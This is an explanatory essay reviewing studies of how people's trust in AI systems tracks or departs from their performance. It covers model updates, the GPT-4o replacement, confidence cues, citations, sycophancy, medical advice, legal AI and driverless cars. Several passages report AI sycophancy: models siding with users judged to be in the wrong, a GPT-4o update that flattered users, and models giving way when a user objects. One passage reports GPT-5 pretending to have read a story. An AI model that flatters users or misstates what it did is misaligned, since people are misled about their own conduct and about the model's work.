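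In the game, people could tell from a few visible features when the system would fail. Language models have no such simple boundary, so a user's knowledge of when one will fail is vaguer, and an update may invalidate less of it. But the user may also find it harder to notice when that knowledge is out of date.

### Benchmark scores that go out of date

Organisations that rely on published test results face the same problem as the clerk. *The Moving Target*, an audit presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested 12 open models, made up of three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It ran each model on five benchmarks related to trust, with three wordings of each benchmark, giving 180 evaluations and 36,000 answers in total.

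Each evaluation had an average of 200 answers, few enough for chance to affect the results. Two models that each have a 70% chance of passing any item would differ by three to four percentage points on average over 200 items by chance alone. The audit therefore compared the changes between neighbouring generations with those expected from chance, and found that the actual changes were much larger. The result held when the auditors scored answers more strictly or left out any one benchmark or model family.

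The auditors recommend against applying one version's trust scores to a later version without retesting. Their measure counts rises and falls alike, so it shows that scores changed but not whether models became less trustworthy. They tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and did not study users. Still, a company that approved a model based on such scores has reason to check the next version before approving it too.

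### Reactions to new releases on Reddit

If people gave each new model credit for its improvements, trust should rise with every major release. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines 197,618 posts about generative AI from 39 forums on Reddit, written between November 30, 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 30, 2025. A language model labelled 29% of the posts as expressing trust, 28% distrust, 7% both and 36% neither.

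The balance between trust and distrust in posts shifted around major releases, but not always in the same direction. Distrust was more common just after ChatGPT's launch. The balance moved toward trust in mid-2023, after GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and distrust then jumped around OpenAI's developer conference that November. By the first half of 2025, trust was slightly more common. Most posts that expressed trust or distrust drew on the writer's own experience with AI, and the most common theme was whether it could do the job.

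The near-even split is approximate. The labelling model missed more trust than distrust, and correcting for its error rates across the full set would put trust ahead by about 32% to 25%. But in the 2,583 posts that human annotators labelled, distrust led by 41% to 35%, and the annotators agreed only modestly with one another. As with the polls, a shift may only reflect a change in who took part.

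### The replacement of GPT-4o

The clearest case of users rejecting a more capable model came a few weeks after that Reddit record ends, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's demonstrations emphasised better results on software-engineering benchmarks and fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Many users complained that GPT-5 did not behave like GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon made the older model available again to paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

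Some users who protested under the hashtag #keep4o described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "robotic". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." But only 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment, and 6% combined attachment with a practical dependence on the model. Other users objected that they had lost the right to choose, or had lost, without warning, a tool their business relied on.

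Some users doubted that GPT-5 was more capable. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, paraphrases one user who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of fiction. The user complained that GPT-5 had made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read a story. A better score in software engineering is weak evidence about literary criticism, so this user may have been right to trust GPT-5 less for that purpose. But Lin (2025) observes in *Your 5 is Not My 4o* that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

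Part of the loss resembles the clerk's. Users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their earlier rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. They had learned how to work with one model, and any replacement would have made some of that knowledge useless. But unlike the clerk, who didn't notice the change and went on trusting the new version too much, they noticed a change of manner immediately, which may have led some of them to trust GPT-5 too little.

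It is less clear what had changed in the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, tested the claims behind the protest and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. It describes an interpretation of the backlash as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that capability had fallen. Warmth of manner affects trust separately from competence, and if that interpretation is right, a model can score as high as before on a clinical measure of empathy and still seem cold to its users.

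Someone can grieve the loss of GPT-4o without distrusting its successor, and still believe everything GPT-5 tells her about tax law. But for someone who used GPT-4o for emotional support, its manner was part of what made it useful. She was also vulnerable in the sense that matters for trust, because she confided in the model and hoped it would help. She could come to trust ChatGPT less for emotional support while trusting its facts as much as before, or more.

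A fall in that trust may also have been justified. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had caused an earlier backlash by making the model flatter users too heavily. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, which suggests it thought some users had trusted GPT-4o more than was good for them. None of these accounts compares users' trust in either model with how well it served them, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss of trust was justified.

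These studies also can't show how many people lost trust, because they rely on what users chose to post. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* found that reactions in roughly the first nine days after GPT-5's release were similar to those over the longer period it studied (correlation 0.78). But reactions at launch are a poor guide to how people will eventually feel about a model. When GPT-4o itself came out, Reddit users complained that OpenAI had overpromised and that they couldn't use the features it had shown.

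OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's behaviour while keeping the name, and has not released an unchanging copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. After GPT-5.1 came out, one Reddit user complained that ChatGPT used a different model from the one they had selected. A user in that position may attribute one version's errors to another, and can't learn how far to trust either.

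## Cues that raise trust without competence

ChatGPT users immediately noticed that GPT-5's manner had changed, but few could tell as quickly whether its answers were more accurate. People who can't check an answer have to judge it by cues such as how confident it sounds, how long it is, whether it names sources and whether it agrees with them.

Judging an answer by its appearance is often sensible. Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers are right, and it names a source in 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 56 are right and name a source, while 12 are wrong and name one, so an answer with a source has an 82% chance of being right. Now suppose the developer makes the assistant name a source in every answer, while its accuracy stays at 70%. A reader who has learned to trust sources will still expect 82% of the answers to be right, so she will overtrust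 the assistant by 12 percentage points.

### Confident and lengthy wording

A language model's internal estimate of whether it is right can be much more accurate than the impression its words give. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each was right. Participants couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

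The first of their two measures is expected calibration error. It groups the estimates into bands of similar confidence, compares average confidence with the share of right answers in each band, and averages the differences:

calibration error = the sum over all bands of (share of estimates in the band) × |average confidence − share of answers that are right|

Suppose a reader gives 60 of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of those are right. She gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and 45% of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

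The second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
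| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was much smaller for GPT-4o mini (0.024) than for GPT-3.5 (0.160), but the discrimination gap was slightly larger. People can therefore trust a model roughly the right amount overall and still not know which answers to doubt. The difference between the two models may also be due to the questions, since only GPT-4o mini answered trivia.

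Participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of the chosen questions correctly, compared with 63% of the full set. People who based their expectations on ordinary questions would therefore overestimate its accuracy on the harder ones. But the choice of questions can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

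In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their real confidence. People's confidence in the answers rose with each step up in stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people spot errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the three models, people's AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a statement of certainty but no explanation.

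To see what would happen if the stated certainty reflected the model's own confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates where the two happened to match. Both gaps narrowed, as the last column of the table shows. But nobody had used a system that matched its wording to its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement for GPT-3.5 was smaller, with an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203.

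Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions either. Participants also gave their own answers to the exam questions, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if you can find a better one, and the participants had no textbook or expert to consult.

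Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be one reason models sound surer than they should. Developers train models partly on people's choices between possible answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Training could therefore make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

### Citations

A citation can raise readers' trust even if they don't check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers without citations, while others saw one or five numbered citations. The citations linked either to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer or to random pages from other participants' questions.

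Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. ChatGPT wrote the answers before the search for pages to cite, so even the relevant pages were not the sources of those answers.

Ding and colleagues have only weak direct evidence for their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. They estimate that citations added 0.39 points to trust, but that the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. This left answers with random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of answers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

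The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is doubtful. Participants could see where a citation led only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. The rest of the time, random and relevant citations looked the same. Much of the penalty may therefore come from differences between the people in the two groups. In that case, random citations raised trust almost as much as relevant ones.

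People who checked citations more often tended to trust the answers less. Checking may not have been the cause, because their ratings didn't fall significantly after a check, even when the citation was random. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that sceptical people are more likely to check. People were also more likely to check when they had more citations. Of the 101 who saw five, 59 checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one.

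Participants trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than other answers. Ding and colleagues suspect that people phrased these questions to fit their existing views and received answers that agreed with them.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

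*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

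People who talked to the approving version rated its capability and dependability 8% higher and its integrity and good will 9% higher, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The higher rating for good will isn't surprising, since the system took their side, but taking someone's side is no evidence of capability.

It is hard to say whether this trust was misplaced, because nobody had established who was right in the participants' own conflicts. The other two experiments are better evidence of overtrust. In them, 1,605 people imagined being a Reddit user whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. They trusted the defence more, even though it contradicted the forum's verdict. The researchers chose disputes with a clear consensus, although a forum can still be wrong.

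All three experiments compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from people losing trust in a critic, but without a neutral comparison the experiments can't show how much.

One experiment also varied the reply's supposed author. People trusted the same words less when they believed an AI had written them, but an approving reply increased their confidence that they were right by just as much. People can distrust a source and still be swayed by it, so a low trust score doesn't mean bad advice is harmless.

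Citations and flattery raise trust modestly. On a 100-point scale, citations added about four points and flattery added between six and ten. In Yang and colleagues' picture experiment, a single error by the aid lowered trust in it by about four or five points. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a few errors that users notice could probably cancel out the effect of either cue. The cues should matter most when users rarely discover errors in the advice.

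### Human-like presentation

Hearing an answer can make it seem more accurate. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, studied 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78. A simulated language model replied either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People in all four generations judged the answers more accurate when the system also spoke them. Saying "I" had no consistent effect, so a human-like feature doesn't automatically raise trust.

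The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like and less competent, and trusted it less, than older people did. Young adults use AI more than other age groups, so familiarity may make people less impressed by how a system presents itself. But the generations differ in many other ways, and a single comparison between them can't isolate the effect of experience with AI.

Human-like behaviour can also lower trust. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 Swedish and Norwegian users of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks in 2024. Most liked its conversational style, and some caught themselves being polite to it. But some found its friendliness excessive or fake, which often made them trust it less. One called My AI "a system to stroke one's ego rather than something constructive".

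The study provides weaker evidence than an experiment would. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, asked open questions instead of measuring trust on a scale, and didn't compare the chatbot with a less friendly one. Some participants had doubts about the friendliness in the first of the three surveys, and others became more comfortable with the chatbot over the month, so the friendliness didn't simply win people over at first and put them off later.

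The participants also trusted My AI more for some purposes than others. One happily followed its recipe for carbonara, which they could judge by tasting the result. Many were reluctant to rely on it for scientific and other factual information because it gave no sources. Landerberg and colleagues found that My AI's conversational style encouraged people to use it without necessarily making them trust it.

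Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with these limits. In one of their experiments, half the replies had a warm, informal style and half had a neutral one. Warmth alone had no significant effect on trust. Approval raised people's belief in the model's integrity less when the style was also warm, perhaps because the combination seemed insincere.

### Medical answers

Most patients can't tell whether medical advice is right, and wrong advice can hurt them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

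About 100 people without medical training took part in each of three experiments. In the first, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, they rated answers without knowing who had written them. They found the accurate AI answers more trustworthy than the doctors', and the less accurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors'. They were also inclined to follow the less accurate advice, some of which could have harmed them.

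Clarity may explain these ratings. Participants rated how well they understood the doctors' answers at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for accurate AI answers and 4.56 for less accurate ones. They found the AI's answers clearer whether or not the answers were accurate, so clarity could not help them find the errors. Length doesn't explain the ratings, because it did not differ significantly. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the accurate AI answers 44 and the less accurate ones 40.

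Cautious wording helps readers only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and that the treatment is to drain the air through a tube. The model answered that surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed". That caution could sound responsible to a patient who saw only the model's answer, but nothing in it would show her that she was considering the wrong treatment.

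The word "overtrust" in the paper's title needs qualification. An answer counted as less accurate if one physician approved it and the other three said "maybe", so the less accurate group includes answers that no physician rejected. Some of the doctors' replies were also hasty and full of typing errors, so they were easy to match. The participants may also have sensed some difference in accuracy, because they rated only the accurate AI answers clearly above the doctors'. And they reported what they would do about imaginary symptoms, which may differ from what they would do about their own.

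Shekar and colleagues also found signs of undertrust. In the third experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. The answers were the same, so at least one of the two levels of trust did not match their quality. Labeling an answer as AI-generated may protect patients from bad advice, but it may also discourage them from following good advice.

Some people are more careful with medical information than with other information. Cohn and colleagues found that baby boomers, the oldest group in their study, were more likely than younger people to check answers about medication and illness against other sources. Finding an answer convincing was not enough for them to act on it.

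### Chatbots and search results

An experiment with 199 people in the United States found no sign that people trust a chatbot more than an ordinary search result, as would be expected if fluent writing by itself made people trust language models too much. Participants answered three obscure general-knowledge questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, with advice from an AI assistant. Half received text written by ChatGPT, and half received extracts from websites selected by Google's search engine. They gained five cents for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one, so trusting bad advice had a small cost.

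On the first question, trust averaged 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's text and 4.99 for Google's. Given the spread of the ratings, any real advantage for ChatGPT was probably at most a third of a point. Trust did not differ significantly over the whole experiment, and people followed the two kinds of advice about equally often. The researchers report that trust fell more for ChatGPT than for Google between the first and second questions, but their test statistic is far too small for the significance they claim, so this finding is best ignored.

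However, the experiment compared one well-written text with another. To create false search results, the researchers took a real extract and replaced the correct detail with ChatGPT's wrong one, so the false results were also well written. They also didn't tell participants where the advice came from. The results suggest that people don't trust a language model's prose more than other well-written prose, but can't show whether people trust well-written prose too much.

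The participants also learned after each question whether the advice had been right, and they adjusted their trust accordingly. By the end, everyone had seen at least one error, and average trust had fallen from 5.01 to 3.46. At the third question, people who had so far received two right answers trusted the assistant more (4.66) than people who had received one right and one wrong (4.20). Patients who ask a chatbot about a symptom seldom get such prompt feedback.

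### As models improve

None of these experiments compared older and newer models on the same questions, so they can't show directly how the effect of these cues changes over time. But models already write fluently even when they are wrong. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study found accurate and inaccurate medical answers equally easy to understand, so a more accurate model is unlikely to stand out by writing better.

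A model's stated confidence could still help readers, to the extent that it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for this across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That is far from perfect, but well above the 0.59 or 0.60 that people managed with ordinary explanations.

In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%, even if its confidence were well calibrated. It would then answer fewer than 40 questions out of 100. Developers have a reason to avoid this, since a model that refuses most questions is not much use. According to the paper, most leading models rarely decline to answer and make many errors as a result.

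A model can also become more accurate without its answers looking any different. The reader who expected 82% of answers with sources to be right was overtrusting an assistant that was right 70% of the time. If the next version is right 95% of the time and still attaches a source to every answer, she will still expect 82%, and so undertrust it by 13 points, unless she checks some answers or hears about the improvement.

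## Why equal performance earns unequal trust in different domains

Even people who know how accurate an AI system is may trust it for one job and refuse it for another. Some doubt that the measured accuracy applies to the second job. Others accept that it does but want something accuracy doesn't provide, such as a person who will answer for the decision. Only the first group's distrust rests on a judgment about performance that could be mistaken.

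### Objective and subjective tasks

In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with over 56,000 participants. They found that people rely on algorithms more for tasks they see as objective, which depend on measurable facts, than for tasks they see as subjective, which depend on opinion or intuition. People also relied on algorithms less when the stakes were high, which can be sensible because users need a higher success rate when errors are more serious.

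In one experiment, researchers advertised financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm and counted clicks. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked on the human's ad and 1.6% on the algorithm's. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Clicks measure interest as much as trust, and the experiment didn't show that the algorithm would give equally good dating advice, so people who avoided it may have been right.

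Another experiment comes closer to holding performance fixed, because everyone considered an algorithm that predicted the value of a stock index, and only the descriptions they read differed. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The difference disappeared among people who had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. Participants may have drawn sensible conclusions from what they read.

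Castelo and colleagues attribute the low trust to a belief that machines lack intuition and emotional ability, and they consider this belief increasingly inaccurate. If they are right, much of the distrust is a mistaken judgment about performance. Evidence may not correct it, because people were less likely to believe that an algorithm outperformed a human when the task seemed subjective, even after seeing evidence that it did. They may have been stubborn, but evidence is also harder to assess when people disagree about what a good result is.

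Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* recommends that marketers make subjective tasks seem more objective, and it describes a test of this on Facebook. An ad for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. The claim made the algorithm more attractive without making it better at finding partners, so this approach could lead people who trusted an algorithm too little to trust it too much.

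### The same advice under two labels

People sometimes prefer an algorithm even for subjective questions. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants make an estimate, see some advice and then revise the estimate. They measured reliance as:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, then receives advice that he weighs 163. If she changes her guess to 152, the weight she gives the advice is 9/20, or 0.45. If she ignores the advice, that weight is 0.

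| Task | Participants | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" | Weight on advice "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would judge a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Both groups received the same numbers, so performance was exactly equal. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so Logg and colleagues could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. They asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

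In the first experiment, the man weighed 164 pounds, one pound more than the advice, so both groups would have done better to follow it almost completely. Both trusted the advice too little, but the "algorithm" group trusted it more, so the participants' preference for the algorithm wasn't overtrust.

The dating results seem to conflict with Castelo and colleagues' findings, possibly because the two studies compared algorithms with different people. Castelo and colleagues' ads offered a human adviser, while Logg and colleagues told participants only about other participants. A person may reasonably think an algorithm knows more than 48 strangers but less than a professional matchmaker. Predicting a stranger's taste in an experiment also matters less than choosing one's own date.

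Logg and colleagues found that participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. They trusted the algorithm too little because they misjudged performance, though they may have overrated themselves more than they underrated the algorithm.

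### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, offers one explanation for both results. It proposes that people prefer AI to humans when they think AI is more capable and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, and prefer humans otherwise. The analysis combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

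The meta-analysis measures preference with Cohen's d, the difference between average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the spread of individual responses. A positive d means responses to AI were more favourable. The value of d was 0.27 when both conditions held (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and −0.50 when either failed (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a person judging AI would give a more favourable response than a person judging a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

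According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. It also explains that coders rated AI's capability and the need for personal treatment in each study. The ratings therefore reflect the coders' judgments, which may differ from what participants thought or how well the systems performed.

The meta-analysis's supplement separates the two conditions. These are the values of d after the removal of eight outliers:

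| Coders' rating of AI's capability | Little need for personal treatment | Greater need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| Low | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People preferred humans to AI unless the AI's capability was high and personal treatment mattered little. If the same holds as systems improve, a better model could lead people to prefer AI for sales forecasts while they still prefer humans for tasks that seem personal.

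However, the comparison is between different tasks, and no study in the table followed one task as AI improved at it. The group with high capability and a greater need for personal treatment is also small, with 27 effect sizes. The pattern still held when the researchers split the tasks at the median ratings and when they excluded the lower-quality studies.

The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that emotion itself is the obstacle. When the researchers sorted tasks by how much emotion they involved rather than by the need for personal treatment, emotion made no significant difference where AI's capability was high. People may resist AI in emotional tasks partly because they think it is bad at them, as Castelo and colleagues suggest.

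Results vary widely around these averages. Even in the most favourable group, the supplement's 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies should find a slight preference for humans. The articles it lists date from 2000 to 2022, and attitudes may have changed since. A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants. It found a smaller average aversion of −0.21, with aversion close to zero in the most recent years.

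People who want personal treatment may be asking for better performance. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses may doubt that a system's average accuracy applies to her, and she could be right. Better data about patients like her would resolve that doubt. But if she wants her doctor to know her and care what happens to her, no accuracy figure can satisfy her, and she isn't mistaken about the system.

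*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a law article, argues that experiments on algorithm aversion are based on a false assumption that the human and the algorithm do the same job. In the article's own study, people's responses depended on whether they saw a mismatch between the human's task and the algorithm's abilities. For example, a clerk who decides benefit claims may also notice that an applicant has misunderstood the form. A system that decides claims just as accurately does only part of the clerk's job, and its accuracy score doesn't measure the rest, which the applicant may need.

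*Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers' preferences between algorithms and humans were even more sensitive to relative costs and benefits than to relative accuracy, and that consumers tended to stay with whichever was the default. It is often reasonable to choose a slightly less accurate service because it is cheaper, but someone who stays with a default may not have considered the alternative.

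### Reading medical scans

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whose information they would prefer to rely on if an AI tool had proved better than a human at reading medical scans. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% chose solely a human and 3% solely AI.

Press reports changed the poll's question. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reported that 81% would still want a human doctor involved in their care if AI proved more reliable. The question was only about reading scans, and it referred to "a human" without specifying a doctor. Newsmax came closer to the actual wording, reporting that 81% preferred a combination to AI alone. As the question was worded, 95% wanted information from a human and 84% wanted it from AI, so the poll shows broad acceptance of AI as well as demand for human input.

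Wanting a human "second opinion" doesn't necessarily show a lack of trust in AI, though Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets it that way. A less accurate second reader can still find cancers that the first one misses. Suppose AI misses 5 cancers in 100 and a human misses 10, and their errors are unrelated. If the hospital follows up whenever either of them sees a cancer, it misses only 0.5 in 100 on average.

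Adding a second reader also causes more false alarms. If AI wrongly flags 5 healthy patients in 100 and the human flags 10, the hospital will call back between 14 and 15 healthy patients in 100. And if the human makes the final decision and ignores the AI, the hospital misses 10 cancers in 100, twice as many as AI would alone. Whether preferring a combination is a good judgment about performance therefore depends on how the hospital combines the two readings, which the question didn't specify.

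The choice of the 14% who wanted only a human is harder to justify on accuracy, since they were told that AI was better. Quinnipiac didn't ask for their reasons, but some may not have believed the claim, and others may have valued something else more than accuracy.

Patients also want to know when AI is involved in their care. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 81% said that healthcare providers should tell them if AI analyses their scans, and the same share said so about AI that makes a diagnosis. Pew asked about disclosure, so the match with Quinnipiac's 81% is a coincidence. A smaller majority, 56%, wanted to know even if AI only scheduled their appointments, where an error would usually do little harm. Making the AI more accurate would not meet this demand. Providers would have to tell patients, which could take only a sentence in an appointment letter.

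Some low trust in medical AI seems to reflect doubts about its ability. Medical Economics (2026) reports two nationally representative surveys in which only 17% of respondents trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. People were more optimistic about AI that helps clinicians detect cancer. Unlike Quinnipiac's question, the diagnosis question didn't specify how accurate the AI was, so respondents had to rely on their own estimates. If they underestimated a particular system, evidence could correct that mistake.

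### Being judged by a person

In court, the losing side may care who made the decision as well as whether it was right. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025 about a fictional dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both sides consult AI about their rights, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents described in their own words the risks and benefits of AI for consultation and for mediation.

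Respondents mentioned error most often as a risk of both AI consultation and AI mediation. For consultation, the next most common concerns were gaps in the AI's legal knowledge, then the lack of a human element. For mediation, the lack of a human element ranked second. The main benefits respondents expected from AI mediation were saving time and money, and relatively few expected fairer or more neutral decisions.

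The "human element" covers different complaints. One respondent wrote that AI can't fully grasp "the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict". If those aspects should affect the outcome, a system that misses them will make worse decisions, so this complaint is about performance. Another respondent thought AI could help people settle out of court, but wrote that in court "it is ultimately the judge who must decide". This complaint is about who has the right to decide, so it would still apply if AI made fewer errors.

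Other respondents preferred AI because it isn't human. One praised its "incorruptibility", and another thought it could consider much more than a judge could. This could be overtrust, since a system without personal interests can still be biased or easy to influence. A third respondent noticed that AI often adopts a user's opinion when the user says something is wrong, which would be a serious fault in a mediator.

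Despite their worries, respondents leaned slightly towards accepting both uses. Their average agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks was 3.29 out of 5 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation. Putting AI in the judge's place raised more concern about the human element without lowering overall acceptance. However, the dispute was modest, and Kieslich and colleagues note that people in other countries may think differently. Respondents might also be less accepting if they were facing prison.

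People who thought AI's recommendations were fair, unbiased and trustworthy were more likely to accept its use. Their knowledge of AI, how often they used it and their opinion of the German legal system made no significant difference. Together, all the factors in the analysis explained only about 11% of the variation in acceptance. A single survey also can't show whether people accept legal AI because they think it's fair, or think it's fair because they already like the idea.

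Accountability is another reason to want a human judge. A judge can explain a ruling, a higher court can overturn it, and the authorities can discipline a judge who takes bribes. An AI system with the same error rate offers none of this by itself. A tenant may therefore reasonably refuse to let it decide her case, even if she believes everything its developers say about its accuracy.

Courts could supply some of this accountability by requiring a named person to review each decision, give reasons for it and hear challenges to it. The tenant's objection would then be weaker. But if the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the tenant has someone to blame but no real check on the decision. She would be wrong to trust the arrangement more just because a person had signed the ruling.

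In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were unwilling to have an AI program as a direct supervisor that assigned their tasks and schedule, and 15% were willing. Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents how well the program would do this. Some may have expected bad schedules, while others may have wanted a boss who could understand why they needed a day off, or distrusted an employer that would replace a human boss with software.

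### Driverless cars

Crashes are easier to count than bad rulings, so driving allows a more direct comparison of trust with performance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. The public has noticed some improvement in self-driving technology. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026.

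Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly. The human drivers have to be on similar roads, at similar hours and in similar weather. People don't report every minor collision, whereas a company may record each one, which makes its cars look worse. Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, but they leave out crashes for which nobody files a claim. When a company chooses the human figures for the comparison, outsiders need to be able to check its choice.

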